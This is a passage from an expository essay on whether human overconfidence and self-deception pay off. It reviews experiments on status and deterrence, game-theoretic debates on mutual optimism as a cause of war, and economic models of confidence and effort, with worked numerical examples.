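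Schwardmann and van der Weele note that their test is stricter than the theory requires, because selection might have given people a permanently inflated self-image in case they met an audience. In the first experiment, the control group, who expected no interview, still overestimated their chances by nearly 8 points, about two thirds of the contestants' overconfidence. Persuasion can explain this only if the bias is permanent. An easy test or the pleasure of thinking well of oneself could also explain it.

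People also deceive themselves when they have nobody in particular to persuade. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, some participants took a test with the answers available, then predicted their scores on later tests without them. Those who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire predicted 6.58 on the second test and got 4.84. They also overestimated their third score, but by the fourth test the gap was no longer significant. A separate measure of how much people try to impress others was unrelated to these errors. *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* also found that people who had seen the answers predicted higher scores than a control group, though the two groups then did equally well.

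Some of these people may have sincerely mistaken borrowed answers for their own knowledge, and the experimenter was an audience they may have wanted to persuade. Still, the results suggest that self-deception can support self-esteem as well as persuasion, or serve no purpose. It also faded after a few rounds of bad news. The Munich employers had just met the people they rated and never learned whether their ratings were accurate. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, quoted as a doubter in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

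An evolutionary account also has to include what people lose by acting on the false belief, and none of these experiments made anyone act on it in a way that could do much harm, as a fight would. With the earlier prize of 2 and injury of −4, a claimant needs a two-thirds chance of winning for a fight to be worthwhile. If she overrates her chances by 6 points, as in Munich, the only fights she will wrongly enter are those in which her true chance is less than 6 points below two thirds, and she will lose at most 0.36 on average in each. A bias of that size could be worth having if even a modest share of rivals gave way to it. The interviews can't show how many would, because employers have nothing to fear from the person they are judging.

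## Overconfidence, social status and the deterrence of rivals

The Munich interviews lasted seconds and ended with a rating. Among people who deal with one another repeatedly, displaying confidence could bring two larger benefits. Colleagues may grant a confident person higher status, meaning more respect and influence, and rivals may avoid competing with her. Colleagues want to follow someone capable and rivals want to avoid contests they would lose, so if her confidence is unfounded, colleagues do badly by following her and rivals give up a prize they could have won.

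In both cases the confident person gains because others change their behaviour, as in the models where opponents react to a visible bias. But others see only the display of confidence, which someone with an accurate view of herself may also be able to produce. A study that finds a benefit from looking confident therefore supports the evolution of false beliefs only if its participants believed what they displayed.

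### Rank for those who seem able

Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy proposed in 2012 that people overrate themselves because it raises their status, and tested the idea in six studies. In one, people placed American cities on a map without borders and estimated how their ability ranked against others'. They then worked on the task with a partner, and each privately rated the other. Partners gave higher status ratings to people who had overrated themselves.

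Another study followed 242 business students in project teams. The students marked which historical names, events and books they recognised on a list that included made-up items such as "Queen Shaddock". Those who claimed to recognise the most made-up items had the highest status in their teams at the end of the semester.

Because the queen is invented, any claim to have heard of her is false. But a student who ticks her name may believe he has heard of her, or he may be bluffing to look well read, and his teammates might admire him just as much either way. The map study comes closer to measuring belief, because people estimated their rank before they had a partner to impress.

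Anderson and his colleagues also found that overconfident people talked more in a group, sounded surer and seemed more relaxed, and that others took this as a sign of competence. In two further studies, people with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident, including when the experimenters had strengthened that desire. This resembles the rise in confidence that Soldà and colleagues and the Munich researchers looked for in people who were about to persuade someone.

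A group can sensibly follow confident people even if it knows some of them are wrong. Suppose half the members of a profession are skilled, and 80% of the skilled and 40% of the unskilled appear confident. Of every 100 people, 40 are skilled and confident and 20 are unskilled and confident, so a confident stranger has a 67% chance of being skilled, compared with 25% for a cautious one. A team choosing a leader with no other information should choose the confident person, though that person will be unskilled about a third of the time.

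In three studies, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that groups still viewed overconfident members positively after learning how good they really were at the task. By then, the members' earlier confidence should no longer have mattered, since an unskilled person who seemed sure of himself is no more useful to a team than one who didn't, and may be less trustworthy.

Evidence that groups forgive exaggeration supports the case for overconfidence more than the case for self-deception. Von Hippel and Trivers thought that others might forgive a sincere error more readily than a lie. If groups forgive exaggeration whether or not it is sincere, a person gains no extra leniency by believing it. Forgiveness may also depend on the setting. Members of a laboratory group lose little by deferring to the wrong person, whereas a team that loses a contract because of its leader's boast may be less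 forgiving.

### Words that others can check

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found a condition under which people do punish exaggeration. Participants judged possible collaborators or advisers who were either overconfident or cautious, and who expressed their level of confidence in words or through their manner. In both cases, participants at first preferred the overconfident ones. They then learned how well each had performed.

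Candidates who had put their overconfidence into words now did worse than the cautious ones. Those who had shown it only through their manner still did better, unless that manner was clearly tied to a claim that could turn out false. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A candidate who says she will finish in the top tenth has made a prediction, but if she only sits up straight and speaks firmly, there is no statement to hold against her if she finishes in the bottom half.

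Because the experimenters chose how confident each candidate appeared, the results show how audiences respond to displayed confidence, but not whether sincere people display it better. They still bear on Trivers's theory. If voice and manner give liars away, a false belief is most useful for controlling these signals, which are also where audiences are most forgiving. But if most people can put on a confident manner at will, audiences will forgive bluffers too, and the false belief adds nothing.

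### Three explanations tested on truck drivers

People who rate themselves too highly might not be seeking status. In *Overconfidence and Social Signalling*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2013) compared three explanations for overconfidence using data from 1,016 trainee truck drivers, who took two cognitive tests and judged how they ranked against the others.

One explanation is honest learning from limited evidence. Benoît and Dubra showed that far more than a fifth of the drivers could reasonably place themselves in the top fifth if they share a common prior, so that their beliefs differ only because their information does, and each reports the fifth that seems likeliest for them. But the drivers who name the top fifth must then come from it more often than from any other fifth. If 100 drivers name the top fifth, and 25 of them belong there and 30 belong in the second, they are not all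 judging correctly, unless the difference is due to chance. Burks and colleagues found that the drivers' judgements broke the restrictions that honest learning imposes.

A second explanation is that people avoid bad news to protect a flattering view of themselves. Someone who has had good news about her ability stops looking for more information, because it could only spoil that view, while someone who has had bad news keeps looking for something better. People with high opinions of themselves should therefore be the least willing to learn their results. The data were inconsistent with this prediction too.

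The remaining explanation is that people overstate their ability in order to impress others. Burks and colleagues found that the drivers' personality traits strongly affected their judgements, in a pattern that fits a concern with what others think. This evidence is indirect, since the study did not vary whether anyone was watching. Burks and colleagues accept that social signalling could work through "a bias in judgment, strategic lying, or both". Their data count against two sources of false belief but do not show that the drivers' beliefs were false. A driver who told the researchers that he was in the top fifth may not have believed it.

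### Two years among schoolboys

Gaining status takes longer than an experiment lasts. In a study published in 2018, Sean Murphy, Fiona Barlow and William von Hippel surveyed 894 high-school boys across two school years. They measured how far the boys overrated their intelligence and sporting ability, and examined whether this predicted better mental health, greater motivation or more popularity.

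Overconfident boys had better mental health at a given time, but there was little evidence that overconfidence improved their mental health later. Happy boys may simply think well of themselves. Overconfidence about sport, but not about intelligence, predicted somewhat more effort, and neither kind predicted improvement in ability. But boys who overrated themselves at sport tended to become more popular.

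The popularity result supports the status theory over a period long enough for classmates to find out who could play. It is a little surprising, because sport exposes exaggeration every week. Measurement error may explain part of it. If the researchers' measure of sporting ability missed some real skill, a boy who had that skill would look overconfident, and his classmates might admire him for playing well. The boys had no evident reason to pose for classmates in a research survey, so their self-ratings are more likely to reflect what they believed than those of people who speak in front of a rival.

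### Keeping competitors out

Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, tested whether stated confidence deters rivals. Participants took an IQ test and could then enter a tournament against one other person, which the higher scorer would win. Before deciding, they could see each other's stated confidence in their scores. Players were likely to enter if they had stated more confidence than their opponent and very unlikely to enter if they had stated less.

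Men overstated their confidence when they benefited from keeping the opponent out. Both men and women understated it when they benefited from luring the opponent in, much as a pool player deliberately misses easy shots so that a stranger will bet against him.

An inherited tendency to overrate oneself would raise self-ratings in both situations, but these players sometimes understated theirs. They adjusted what they said to the opponent they wanted, which looks like bluffing. The published version, *Self-confidence and strategic behavior* (2018), reports evidence that people can exaggerate unconsciously, and that they do so in environments that seem familiar. But a player might exaggerate out of habit and still use an accurate estimate to decide whether to enter, so only a private, paid prediction would show what he believed.

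A statement of confidence might deter even a rival who doesn't believe it. Suppose two equally skilled players would each gain 2 by winning and lose 4 by losing, and a player who enters alone gets 2. If both expect the player who states higher confidence to enter, she does best to enter, because she gets 2 unopposed, and her rival does best to stay out, because he gets 0 instead of losing 1 on average. The statements serve here only to settle who gives way, and neither player need hold a false belief about anyone's skill. This arrangement could not last if lying had no drawbacks, because everyone would then state complete confidence.

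The statements are less direct in tests of romantic competition. In *The Role of Overconfidence in Romantic Desirability and Competition* (2015), Murphy, von Hippel and colleagues report four studies and a computer simulation. More than 3,000 men and women took part in the online experiments, according to the University of Queensland (2015). The researchers measured participants' confidence and then asked them to write dating profiles, which members of the opposite sex rated.

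Readers saw the overconfident writers as more confident, which made them more desirable, but also as more arrogant, which made them less desirable. The advantage of overconfidence came from competition with rivals, because people were less willing to compete with someone who seemed confident and arrogant, and overconfident people were themselves more willing to compete. In an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers explain that in their simulation the harm from arrogance disappeared as competition increased, while the benefit of confidence grew.

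Suppose a competitor approaches a woman, and each potential rival also approaches her with probability 0.5 if the competitor seems ordinary and 0.4 if he seems overconfident. She chooses at random among those who approach, but 10% of the time when she would have chosen the overconfident competitor, she rejects him for his arrogance. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Potential rivals | Success of an ordinary competitor | Success of an overconfident competitor |
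|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Two | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Four | 0.39 | 0.42 |

With no rivals, overconfidence only does harm. With two, deterrence just offsets that harm, and with four the overconfident competitor is clearly ahead. The advantage shrinks if overconfidence becomes common, since overconfident rivals are more willing to compete. The calculation also leaves out wasted effort. Harper, Stanley and colleagues, in *The Role of Accurate Self-Assessments in Optimising Mate Choice*, start from the idea that people seek the best partner they can get in exchange for their own desirability, which implies that someone who overrates himself will spend time pursuing people who turn him down.

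The researchers measured confidence before participants wrote their profiles, so the overconfidence is less likely to have been a pose for readers. However, they did not assign it at random, so another trait, such as extraversion, could explain both the inflated self-ratings and the bold profiles. Someone with an accurate view of their own ability who had read the results could also write a boastful profile. The greater willingness to compete is harder to explain as a pose because it is a decision about oneself, but a low threshold for deciding to compete would also produce it.

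### Who can call the bluff

Others need evidence of exaggeration and a reason to act on that evidence before they will punish it. One of these is missing when overconfidence is used to gain status, and the other is missing when it is used to deter rivals.

A person with high status usually has to act in ways that give others evidence of her ability. A team leader, for example, makes decisions, and the team sees how they turn out. But it may not be in any one member's interest to expose her poor decisions. Suppose they lower the payoff of each of five members by 1, and a member who challenges her loses 2 in goodwill. The team would gain 5 from the challenge, but the challenger would gain only 1 of that, so each member does better by waiting for somebody else to act. Her claims about her ability can therefore survive evidence against them, especially if she conveyed them through her manner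 rather than in words that others could quote back to her.

A rival has a much better reason to test a claim, because he takes the whole prize if it proves false. But if he stays out, he never learns whether he would have won. Suppose he thinks he would beat a confident claimant 40% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. With a prize of 2 and an injury of −4, he avoids contests that would earn him 0.8 on average. He can discover his error only by watching others fight, or from the occasional fight he enters by mistake.

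Exaggeration should therefore last longest between strangers who meet once, where ability is hard to measure, where people convey confidence without making explicit claims, and where many people share the harm, so no one gains much by objecting. It should be weakest between neighbours who compete repeatedly in contests with clear results and can watch one another compete. Finding this pattern would not show whether bluffers or sincere believers are more common, because others can discover the exaggeration in either case. The schoolboys fit the prediction poorly, because their popularity went with overconfidence about sport, where results are clear.

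The prediction is also hard to test because confidence spreads between people. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues randomly paired people to work together and found that partners converged in how far they overrated their own rank. Overconfidence could therefore be common in a profession because newcomers pick it up from colleagues, even if it no longer benefits anyone there. Convergence could also weaken deterrence, because a rival who responds to a confident opponent by thinking better of himself has less reason to stay out. However, the partners in the study were collaborating, and competitors may not influence each other in the same way.

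## Mutual optimism as a cause of war

Confidence deters a rival only if the rival is less confident, so neither side gives way when both expect to do well. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Scholars of war call this disagreement mutual optimism, meaning that the two sides' estimated chances of winning add up to more than one.

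War uses up resources that states could have shared, so it is hard to see why they fight unless they disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each state loses 0.1 from the fighting. A state that puts its chance of winning at 0.7 expects 0.6 from war, so it will refuse any smaller share. If its rival puts its own chance at 0.3, the rival will refuse anything below 0.2, and any division that gives the first state between 0.6 and 0.8 is acceptable to both. But if the rival puts its chance at 0.6, it will demand at least 0.5. The two minimum demands then add up to 1.1, which is more than the territory is worth, so no division satisfies both states.

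Mild optimism does not prevent a deal here, because a deal exists as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.2, which is 1 plus the combined costs of war. A deal can be impossible even when one side thinks it will probably lose. For example, estimates of 0.9 and 0.4 add up to 1.3.

### Why rational leaders should doubt their own optimism

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked how rational leaders could disagree about relative strength. He considered three answers. Emotion may distort their estimates, as when leaders believe nationalist talk about the courage of their own soldiers. War is also complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. Finally, each side may know things the other doesn't, such as its own war plans or what its allies will do.

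Fearon accepted only the last answer as fully rational. He relied on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Blainey's account fits the first answer, since he blamed moods that "cannot be grounded in fact."

Private information alone doesn't explain war, though. A rational leader knows that the enemy has secrets too, so she should doubt her own estimate. If both sides pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and could find a deal that both preferred to war. Fearon argued that they fail to do this because they have an incentive to misrepresent what they know. A weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so such claims aren't credible. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but the German government had already expected "some blustering in St.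 Petersburg." A state can make its threats more believable by mobilising troops, but this can increase the risk of war.

States also hide strengths that an enemy could prepare for. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked immediately. The two estimated probabilities of winning added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew more than Russian leaders did about the recent reforms of Japan's largely untested army. Russia refused to make real concessions because it thought Japan would not dare to attack.

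Fearon also rejected Blainey's claim that war requires a disagreement about strength. Two states can agree on the odds of winning and still fight if one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. Fearon accepted only one other strictly rational explanation for war, that states may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer to fighting.

### A proof that mutual optimism cannot cause war

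Fey and Ramsay (2007) go further in *Mutual Optimism and War*, arguing that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational leaders. They start with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

Someone who ignores the other player's reasoning will play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with those numbers, Alice should refuse with a 4, which can at best tie. She should also refuse with a 5, which would win, tie and lose equally often and still cost her the fee. That leaves only 6s, and two players who both hold a 6 will tie and still pay the fee, so nobody plays.

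The same reasoning applies to armies. Suppose each country's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each country knows only the quality of its own. Evenly matched armies have equal chances, and a strong army beats a weak one 80% of the time. A country with a strong army puts its chance of winning at 0.65. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, that country expects a payoff of 0.55 from fighting and would turn down an equal split. But only a country with a strong army would do so. Once it sees its rival turn down the split too, it should lower its estimate to 0.5 and expect only 0.4 from war, so it should accept the split.

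Fey and Ramsay's theorem covers any situation in which war occurs only if both sides stand firm and either can choose a negotiated settlement instead. The settlement may depend on the facts of the situation but not on which side asked for it. The proof has four steps:

1. The countries share a common prior, so they start with the same probabilities for every possible situation and differ only in what they have learned since.
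2. War is a public event. When it comes, both sides know that both have chosen to fight, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. This is what "common knowledge" means.
3. Consider all the situations in which war would occur. Country 1 chooses to fight in each of them, so averaged over them all, its chance of winning must be at least its share of the settlement plus its war costs. The same holds for country 2.
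4. Add the two conditions together. The chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the shares of the settlement. So 1 would have to be at least as large as 1 plus both sides' war costs, which is impossible.

The theorem resembles "no-trade" results in economics, which show that two people can't have common knowledge that both will gain from trading a risky asset. A buyer who knows that the seller is equally well informed should wonder why the seller is eager to sell.

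### Who can stop a war

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that Fey and Ramsay's theorem depends on letting one side impose peace on the other. In one of their examples, the two sides are equally likely to win, war costs each of them 1/4, and the settlement gives one side 4/5 and the other 1/5. The second side expects 1/4 from war, so it would rather fight than settle. But under the theorem's rules, the first side can choose to negotiate, and the second then has to accept 1/5.

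Slantchev and Tarar prefer a standard bargaining model in which one state makes an offer and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose a state holds a territory worth 1 and faces a challenger whose chance of winning a war is 0.25 if it is weak and 0.75 if it is strong. War costs each side 0.1, so a weak challenger will accept 0.15, but a strong one will accept no less than 0.65. The holder doesn't know which type it faces. If it thinks each is equally likely, offering 0.65 leaves it with a certain 0.35. Offering 0.15 leaves it with 0.85 if the challenger is weak and an expected 0.15 from war if the challenger is strong, an average of 0.5. The holder therefore offers 0.15, and a strong challenger attacks.

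With these numbers, the holder makes the small offer whenever she thinks the probability of a strong challenger is below about 0.71. Slantchev and Tarar call her optimistic in that case, and the challenger optimistic if he is strong. By these definitions, war occurs if and only if both are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay had already objected to this kind of model because its rules don't allow a second offer. Once the challenger rejects the small offer, the holder knows he is strong and would gladly offer 0.65. With a "hot line" to the enemy, she would make that offer and avoid the war. Slantchev and Tarar give two answers. If there are more than two possible strengths, the holder may still be optimistic enough after a rejection to make another offer that is too low. And if she could always stop the war by making another offer, she could keep the territory forever by making offers that the challenger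 rejects.

The dispute is therefore about whether a state that wants peace can have it without offering terms that the other side prefers to war. Fey and Ramsay assume that it can, because otherwise one optimistic state could start a war alone, and the optimism behind the war would not be mutual. Slantchev and Tarar's assumption is closer to most real crises, because a country can't decline an invasion. But their model also changes the effect of mutual optimism. The table, calculated from the numbers above, shows what happens when the challenger is in fact strong.

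| Holder's probability that the challenger is strong | Her estimated chance of winning | Sum of both sides' estimates | Does a division exist that both prefer to war? | Her offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | No | 0.15 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 1.15 | Yes | 0.15 | War |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.10 | Yes | 0.65 | Peace |

In the middle row, the two sides could have agreed on a division, but the holder gambled on getting a better one. In the bottom row, the estimates still sum to more than one, but there is no war. In their rejoinder, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) conclude that when either side can choose to fight, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. In the bargaining model, optimism makes the gamble more attractive, but war also depends on the holder's willingness to risk it for better terms.

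The theorem does not cover contests in which the side that yields gets nothing. Fey and Ramsay describe two equally strong sides that each choose to stand firm or negotiate. If only one stands firm, it gets 1 and its rival gets 0. If both negotiate, each gets a half, and if both stand firm, they fight and each gets a half minus the cost of war. When that cost is below a half, both stand firm even though neither is mistaken. Fey and Ramsay exclude this case because optimism plays no part in it, but it is the Hawk-Dove game with a prize large enough to be worth fighting for. In Johnson and Fowler's contest, an individual that yields also gets nothing, so overconfidence can produce fights there without contradicting the theorem.

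### How an evolved bias breaks the common prior

Smith and Stam (2004) showed that war can result when the two sides do not share a common prior. An inherited tendency to overrate oneself has the same effect. If the two countries in the earlier example both have strong armies, and each knows this about the other, their true chances are even. But if each overrates its own chance by 0.15, each puts it at 0.65 and demands at least 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Sharing information won't help, because they have already shared everything and each concludes from their disagreement that the other is wrong.

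To cause war on its own, the bias has to be large relative to the cost of fighting. If war costs each side 0.1, two sides that each overrate their chances by less than 0.1 can still find a deal. But a small bias may matter in a crisis where private information already leads the two sides to disagree about their chances.

Some biases in handling evidence don't lead to war. Fey and Ramsay extended their theorem to leaders who notice good news but overlook bad news. Such a leader is overconfident on average. But when he misses a bad report, he uses the estimate he would have had without any report, and the proof still works because that estimate is right on average over the cases it covers. The proof fails if leaders can rule out the true situation, for instance by becoming certain that a strong enemy is weak. A self-deceived leader who avoids unwelcome evidence may therefore be less dangerous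 than one who believes something that the evidence excludes.

Fey and Ramsay proved that a model in which rational leaders have different priors is equivalent to one in which leaders share a prior but process information badly. They preferred the second kind of model because the first leaves the difference in priors unexplained. Evolutionary theories of overconfidence offer one possible explanation.

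In *Is military incompetence adaptive?* (1999), the primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed an evolutionary explanation for why commanders underrate the enemy and attack against the odds. He linked these mistakes to positive illusions, which might have helped people in fights by making them more determined or by bluffing opponents into retreat. If the bluffing explanation is right, the same illusions that prevent some fights lead to military disasters when both sides hold them and neither backs down.

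Bluffing works only if opponents assess each other before they fight, so it explains overconfidence in open confrontations better than in surprise raids. The explanation is also harder to apply to a modern cabinet choosing war than to two bands of men shouting at each other. A bias about one's own strength would have to extend to estimates of an army of strangers, and the enemy may never see the leader whose conviction is supposed to frighten them.

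### Selection among states

A bias could also spread through competition between states, whatever its origin in individuals. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson and colleagues tested this with a simulation on a grid of 30 by 30 provinces, initially divided among 50 states. Each state multiplies its own resources by a fixed confidence factor when deciding whether to attack, so a state with a factor of 2 acts as if it were twice as strong as it is. The median factor at the start is 1, which represents an accurate self-assessment. States see their rivals' true strength, so overconfidence can't work as a bluff.

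In each round, a state collects resources from its provinces and attacks the neighbour it is most likely to beat, if it estimates its chance of winning at more than one half. The true resources each side commits determine the odds, and the winner takes a province. If a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent states with the same confidence factor. In most runs, one state ended up controlling the whole grid.

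Johnson and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times for every combination of several grid sizes, numbers of states and other settings. The median final confidence factor was above 1 for every combination, ranging from 1.05 to 3.09 and averaging 1.61. States with extreme overconfidence did badly. The researchers give three reasons for the success of moderate overconfidence:

- **More chances to grow.** Overconfident states fight more wars. Many are destroyed, but a few win several in a row, and their extra provinces make them stronger in later wars.
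- **Shared victims.** A weak state often faces attacks from several neighbours at once and has to split its defences. States that attack more often benefit from this more often.
- **Reluctant attackers.** If states attack only when they see an overwhelming advantage, accurate states pass up wars that they would probably win.

The first reason resembles van Veelen and Nowak's roulette example, since the state that survives a run is the most successful, not a typical one. In the third, a bias again corrects a badly placed decision threshold. When Johnson and colleagues let states attack at odds below one half, underconfident states did best. As in the contest model, an accurate state with a suitable threshold would do just as well.

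In the main simulations, a state could lose only territory in a war. When fighting also used up resources on both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank as the damage grew. Johnson and colleagues think overconfidence probably no longer benefits states, because modern wars are expensive. They add that the leaders who decide on war may gain from it without suffering the harm it does, so the damage to their country might do little to select against the bias.

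### Telling bias from bad luck and private information

According to historical counts cited by Johnson and colleagues, states have lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started since 1500, and most of those they started since 1945. These figures are weak evidence of overconfidence. A state that attacks whenever its chance of winning is 0.6 will lose 40% of its wars on average without misjudging its chances. A state with accurate beliefs can even lose most of the wars it starts. If it holds only 0.2 of a territory worth 1 and war costs it 0.1, an attack with a 40% chance of winning the whole territory is worth 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it already holds.

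Studying only wars also exaggerates bias. Suppose that in every crisis the two sides are evenly matched, and each independently estimates its chance of winning at either 0.35 or 0.65, with equal probability. If they take these estimates at face value and fighting would lose each side 0.1 of the value of the prize, they go to war only when both estimates are 0.65, which happens in a quarter of crises. Both sides are overconfident in every war, yet their estimates across all crises average 0.5. A historian who studied only the wars would conclude that leaders are systematically overconfident, even though their errors were random.

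Including crises that ended peacefully doesn't fully solve the problem. Johnson and colleagues cite case studies in which decision-makers' confidence during a crisis was associated with whether war broke out, but the example above would produce the same association without any bias. The political science article *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads.

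The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 seems better explained by private information than by self-flattery. Most European observers also expected Russia to win, though they had no reason to flatter its army. These observers and Russia's leaders may have shared a prejudice about Japan, but the leaders did not rate their chances higher than outsiders did.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can record people's expectations before anyone fights. In a 2006 war game run by Johnson, Wrangham and others, overconfident players were more likely to make unprovoked attacks. This links overconfidence to aggression more directly than the historical counts do. But players could attack without the victim's agreement, so the finding concerns one side's optimism, not mutual optimism. If the players' confidence wasn't assigned at random, those who already wanted to attack may have talked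 themselves into expecting success.

The largest body of evidence about officials comes from Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which analysed more than 60,000 assessments by about 1,900 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the probability that statements about the present and future were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only about 60% of the time (Dartmouth, *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, 2025).

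Private information can't explain this gap. Someone with secret knowledge should give different probabilities from other people, but the things she calls 90% likely should still happen about 90% of the time. Bad luck is also unlikely to explain it over so many assessments, although many officials may have misjudged the same statements. As Dorst argued about similar experiments, an unrepresentative choice of questions could account for part of the gap.

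The officials were overprecise, but mutual optimism requires each side to err in its own favour. Overprecision can, however, widen an existing disagreement. Suppose two states each have favourable evidence that the other lacks, which justifies each in estimating its chance of winning at 0.6. Each demands a share of at least 0.5, so an equal split just satisfies both. If both become as overprecise as Friedman's officials and raise their estimates to 0.9, each demands 0.8 and no deal is possible. But if the evidence makes both states doubt that they will win, overprecision lowers their estimates further and makes a deal easier.

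Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning that they too often judged false statements to be true. Whether this favours war may depend on how advisers put the question, since an official with this tendency would be too ready to agree either that his side will win or that it will lose. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' accuracy, so at least part of the problem is easier to correct than an illusion that persists despite contrary evidence. The study does not show whether officials on opposing sides, given the same information about a possible war, would each still favour their own side.

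## Overconfidence that pays by increasing effort

In the models described so far, overconfident individuals benefit because rivals yield, audiences believe them, or they claim prizes that nobody contests. Economists have also modelled people who benefit from a false belief while working alone. Some of these models develop Bandura's point that confidence can make people try harder.

### Giving up too early

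Many people plan on Sunday to start a task on Monday, and on Monday decide to start on Tuesday. They overvalue the present, so when the time comes to start, the effort seems to outweigh the reward. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) shows that someone with this weakness can gain from overrating her ability.

In their model, a person makes an unpleasant effort now for a chance of a later reward, and her ability is her chance of success. When she has to start, she multiplies the future reward by a factor β, which is less than one. When she plans ahead, the effort and the reward both lie in the future, so β shrinks both equally and doesn't affect the comparison. She may therefore plan to do a task and then not do it.

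Suppose the reward is worth 100, the effort lowers her payoff by 30, and β is 0.5. These illustrative numbers do not come from the paper. If her true chance of success is 0.5, the task is worth 20 on average. But when she has to start, the reward feels worth only 25, so she quits. If she believes her chance is 0.7, the reward feels worth 35 and she persists.

The same belief harms her if her true chance is 0.2, because she persists and loses 10 on average when an accurate belief would have made her quit. If she believes her chance is 0.7 in both situations, she gains 20 in the first and loses 10 in the second, so the belief benefits her on average only if the first occurs more than a third of the time.

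A bias that scaled with the true chance of success would do better. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that the person, when planning ahead, would want her later self to believe that her chance is the true one divided by β, which here doubles it. A true chance of 0.5 would then seem certain, and she would persist. A true chance of 0.2 would seem like 0.4, the reward would feel worth 20, and she would rightly quit. The false belief cancels her tendency to overvalue the present, much as Johnson and Fowler's bias corrects a rule that ignores the size of the prize.

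An accurate person with self-control makes the same choices, because she persists whenever her chance is above 0.3. An accurate person without self-control could use a commitment device, such as promising to pay a friend 10 on the spot if she quits. If her chance is 0.5, persisting feels like a loss of 5, so she would rather persist than pay 10. She would make the promise only for tasks worth finishing, so she would lose nothing when her chance is 0.2. Unlike the promise, the inflated belief would also distort her other decisions, as in Kurzban's example of the mouse.

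Animals can't use commitment devices such as leaving a deposit with a friend, though, and people who rely on private resolutions have to believe that they will keep them. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and personal rules*, model people who judge their willpower from their past actions. In that model, the self-control people can achieve rises with their self-confidence, so self-control is not a complete substitute for confidence.

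Selection could have removed the weakness instead of adding a false belief to offset it. *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2004) describes a possible reason it did not, from a 1994 model by Michael Waldman in which people dislike effort and overconfidence makes them work harder. Having neither trait would be best, but once everyone has both, selection can fail to remove them.

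Suppose fitness is 4 for people with neither trait, 3 for people with both and 2 for people with only one. In a population where everyone has both, losing either trait alone lowers fitness from 3 to 2. A rare person with neither is fitter than the rest, but sexual reproduction breaks up her combination. If each child takes after one parent at random for each trait, only a quarter of her children will also have neither. When everyone else averages 2 children, she averages 2.67, of whom 0.67 are like her, so her type dies out. This gives a mechanism for the fitness valley that Johnson and colleagues proposed, although it depends on how the two traits interact and on how people inherit them.

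### Avoiding and forgetting bad news

In Bénabou and Tirole's first model, people can benefit from confidence without believing anything false. Suppose a person's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and a test would reveal which. Without the test, she puts her chance at 0.7, persists and earns 40 on average. With it, she persists only if her chance is 0.9, so she earns 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 30. She therefore does better to skip the test, though someone with self-control would never gain by skipping it.

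If only one person in five had the higher chance, her estimate without the test would be 0.58. She wouldn't try, and taking the test would be worth 12. So confident people have more to lose from learning about themselves, while people who doubt themselves look for feedback.

People also receive bad news without seeking it, and can then try to forget it. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people know they do this, and so don't take a lack of bad memories at face value. If a person always forgets bad news, she learns nothing from having no bad memories. When good and bad news are equally likely, she rates her chance at 0.7 after either.

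With an effort of 30, this has the same benefit as skipping the test. But with an effort of 40, someone who could trust her good news would persist, because a chance of 0.9 makes the reward feel worth 45, and she would gain 50 on average. The habitual forgetter doubts her good news, feels a reward of only 35 and quits. With these numbers, forgetting is beneficial only if the harder tasks make up less than two sevenths of all tasks. Bénabou and Tirole conclude more generally that self-deception is beneficial when tasks hard enough for this self-doubt to make people quit are rare. They also show that a person can remain in denial even when honesty would make her better off.

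Most people can be overconfident in this model. If four fifths of them have a 0.5 chance of success and forget the bad news, they estimate their chance at 0.58, which is 0.08 too high. The remaining fifth, whose chance is 0.9, also estimate 0.58, which is 0.32 too low. The errors average zero, as with Benoît and Dubra's drivers. The model therefore explains a population that overestimates on average only if people are partly unaware of their own forgetting.

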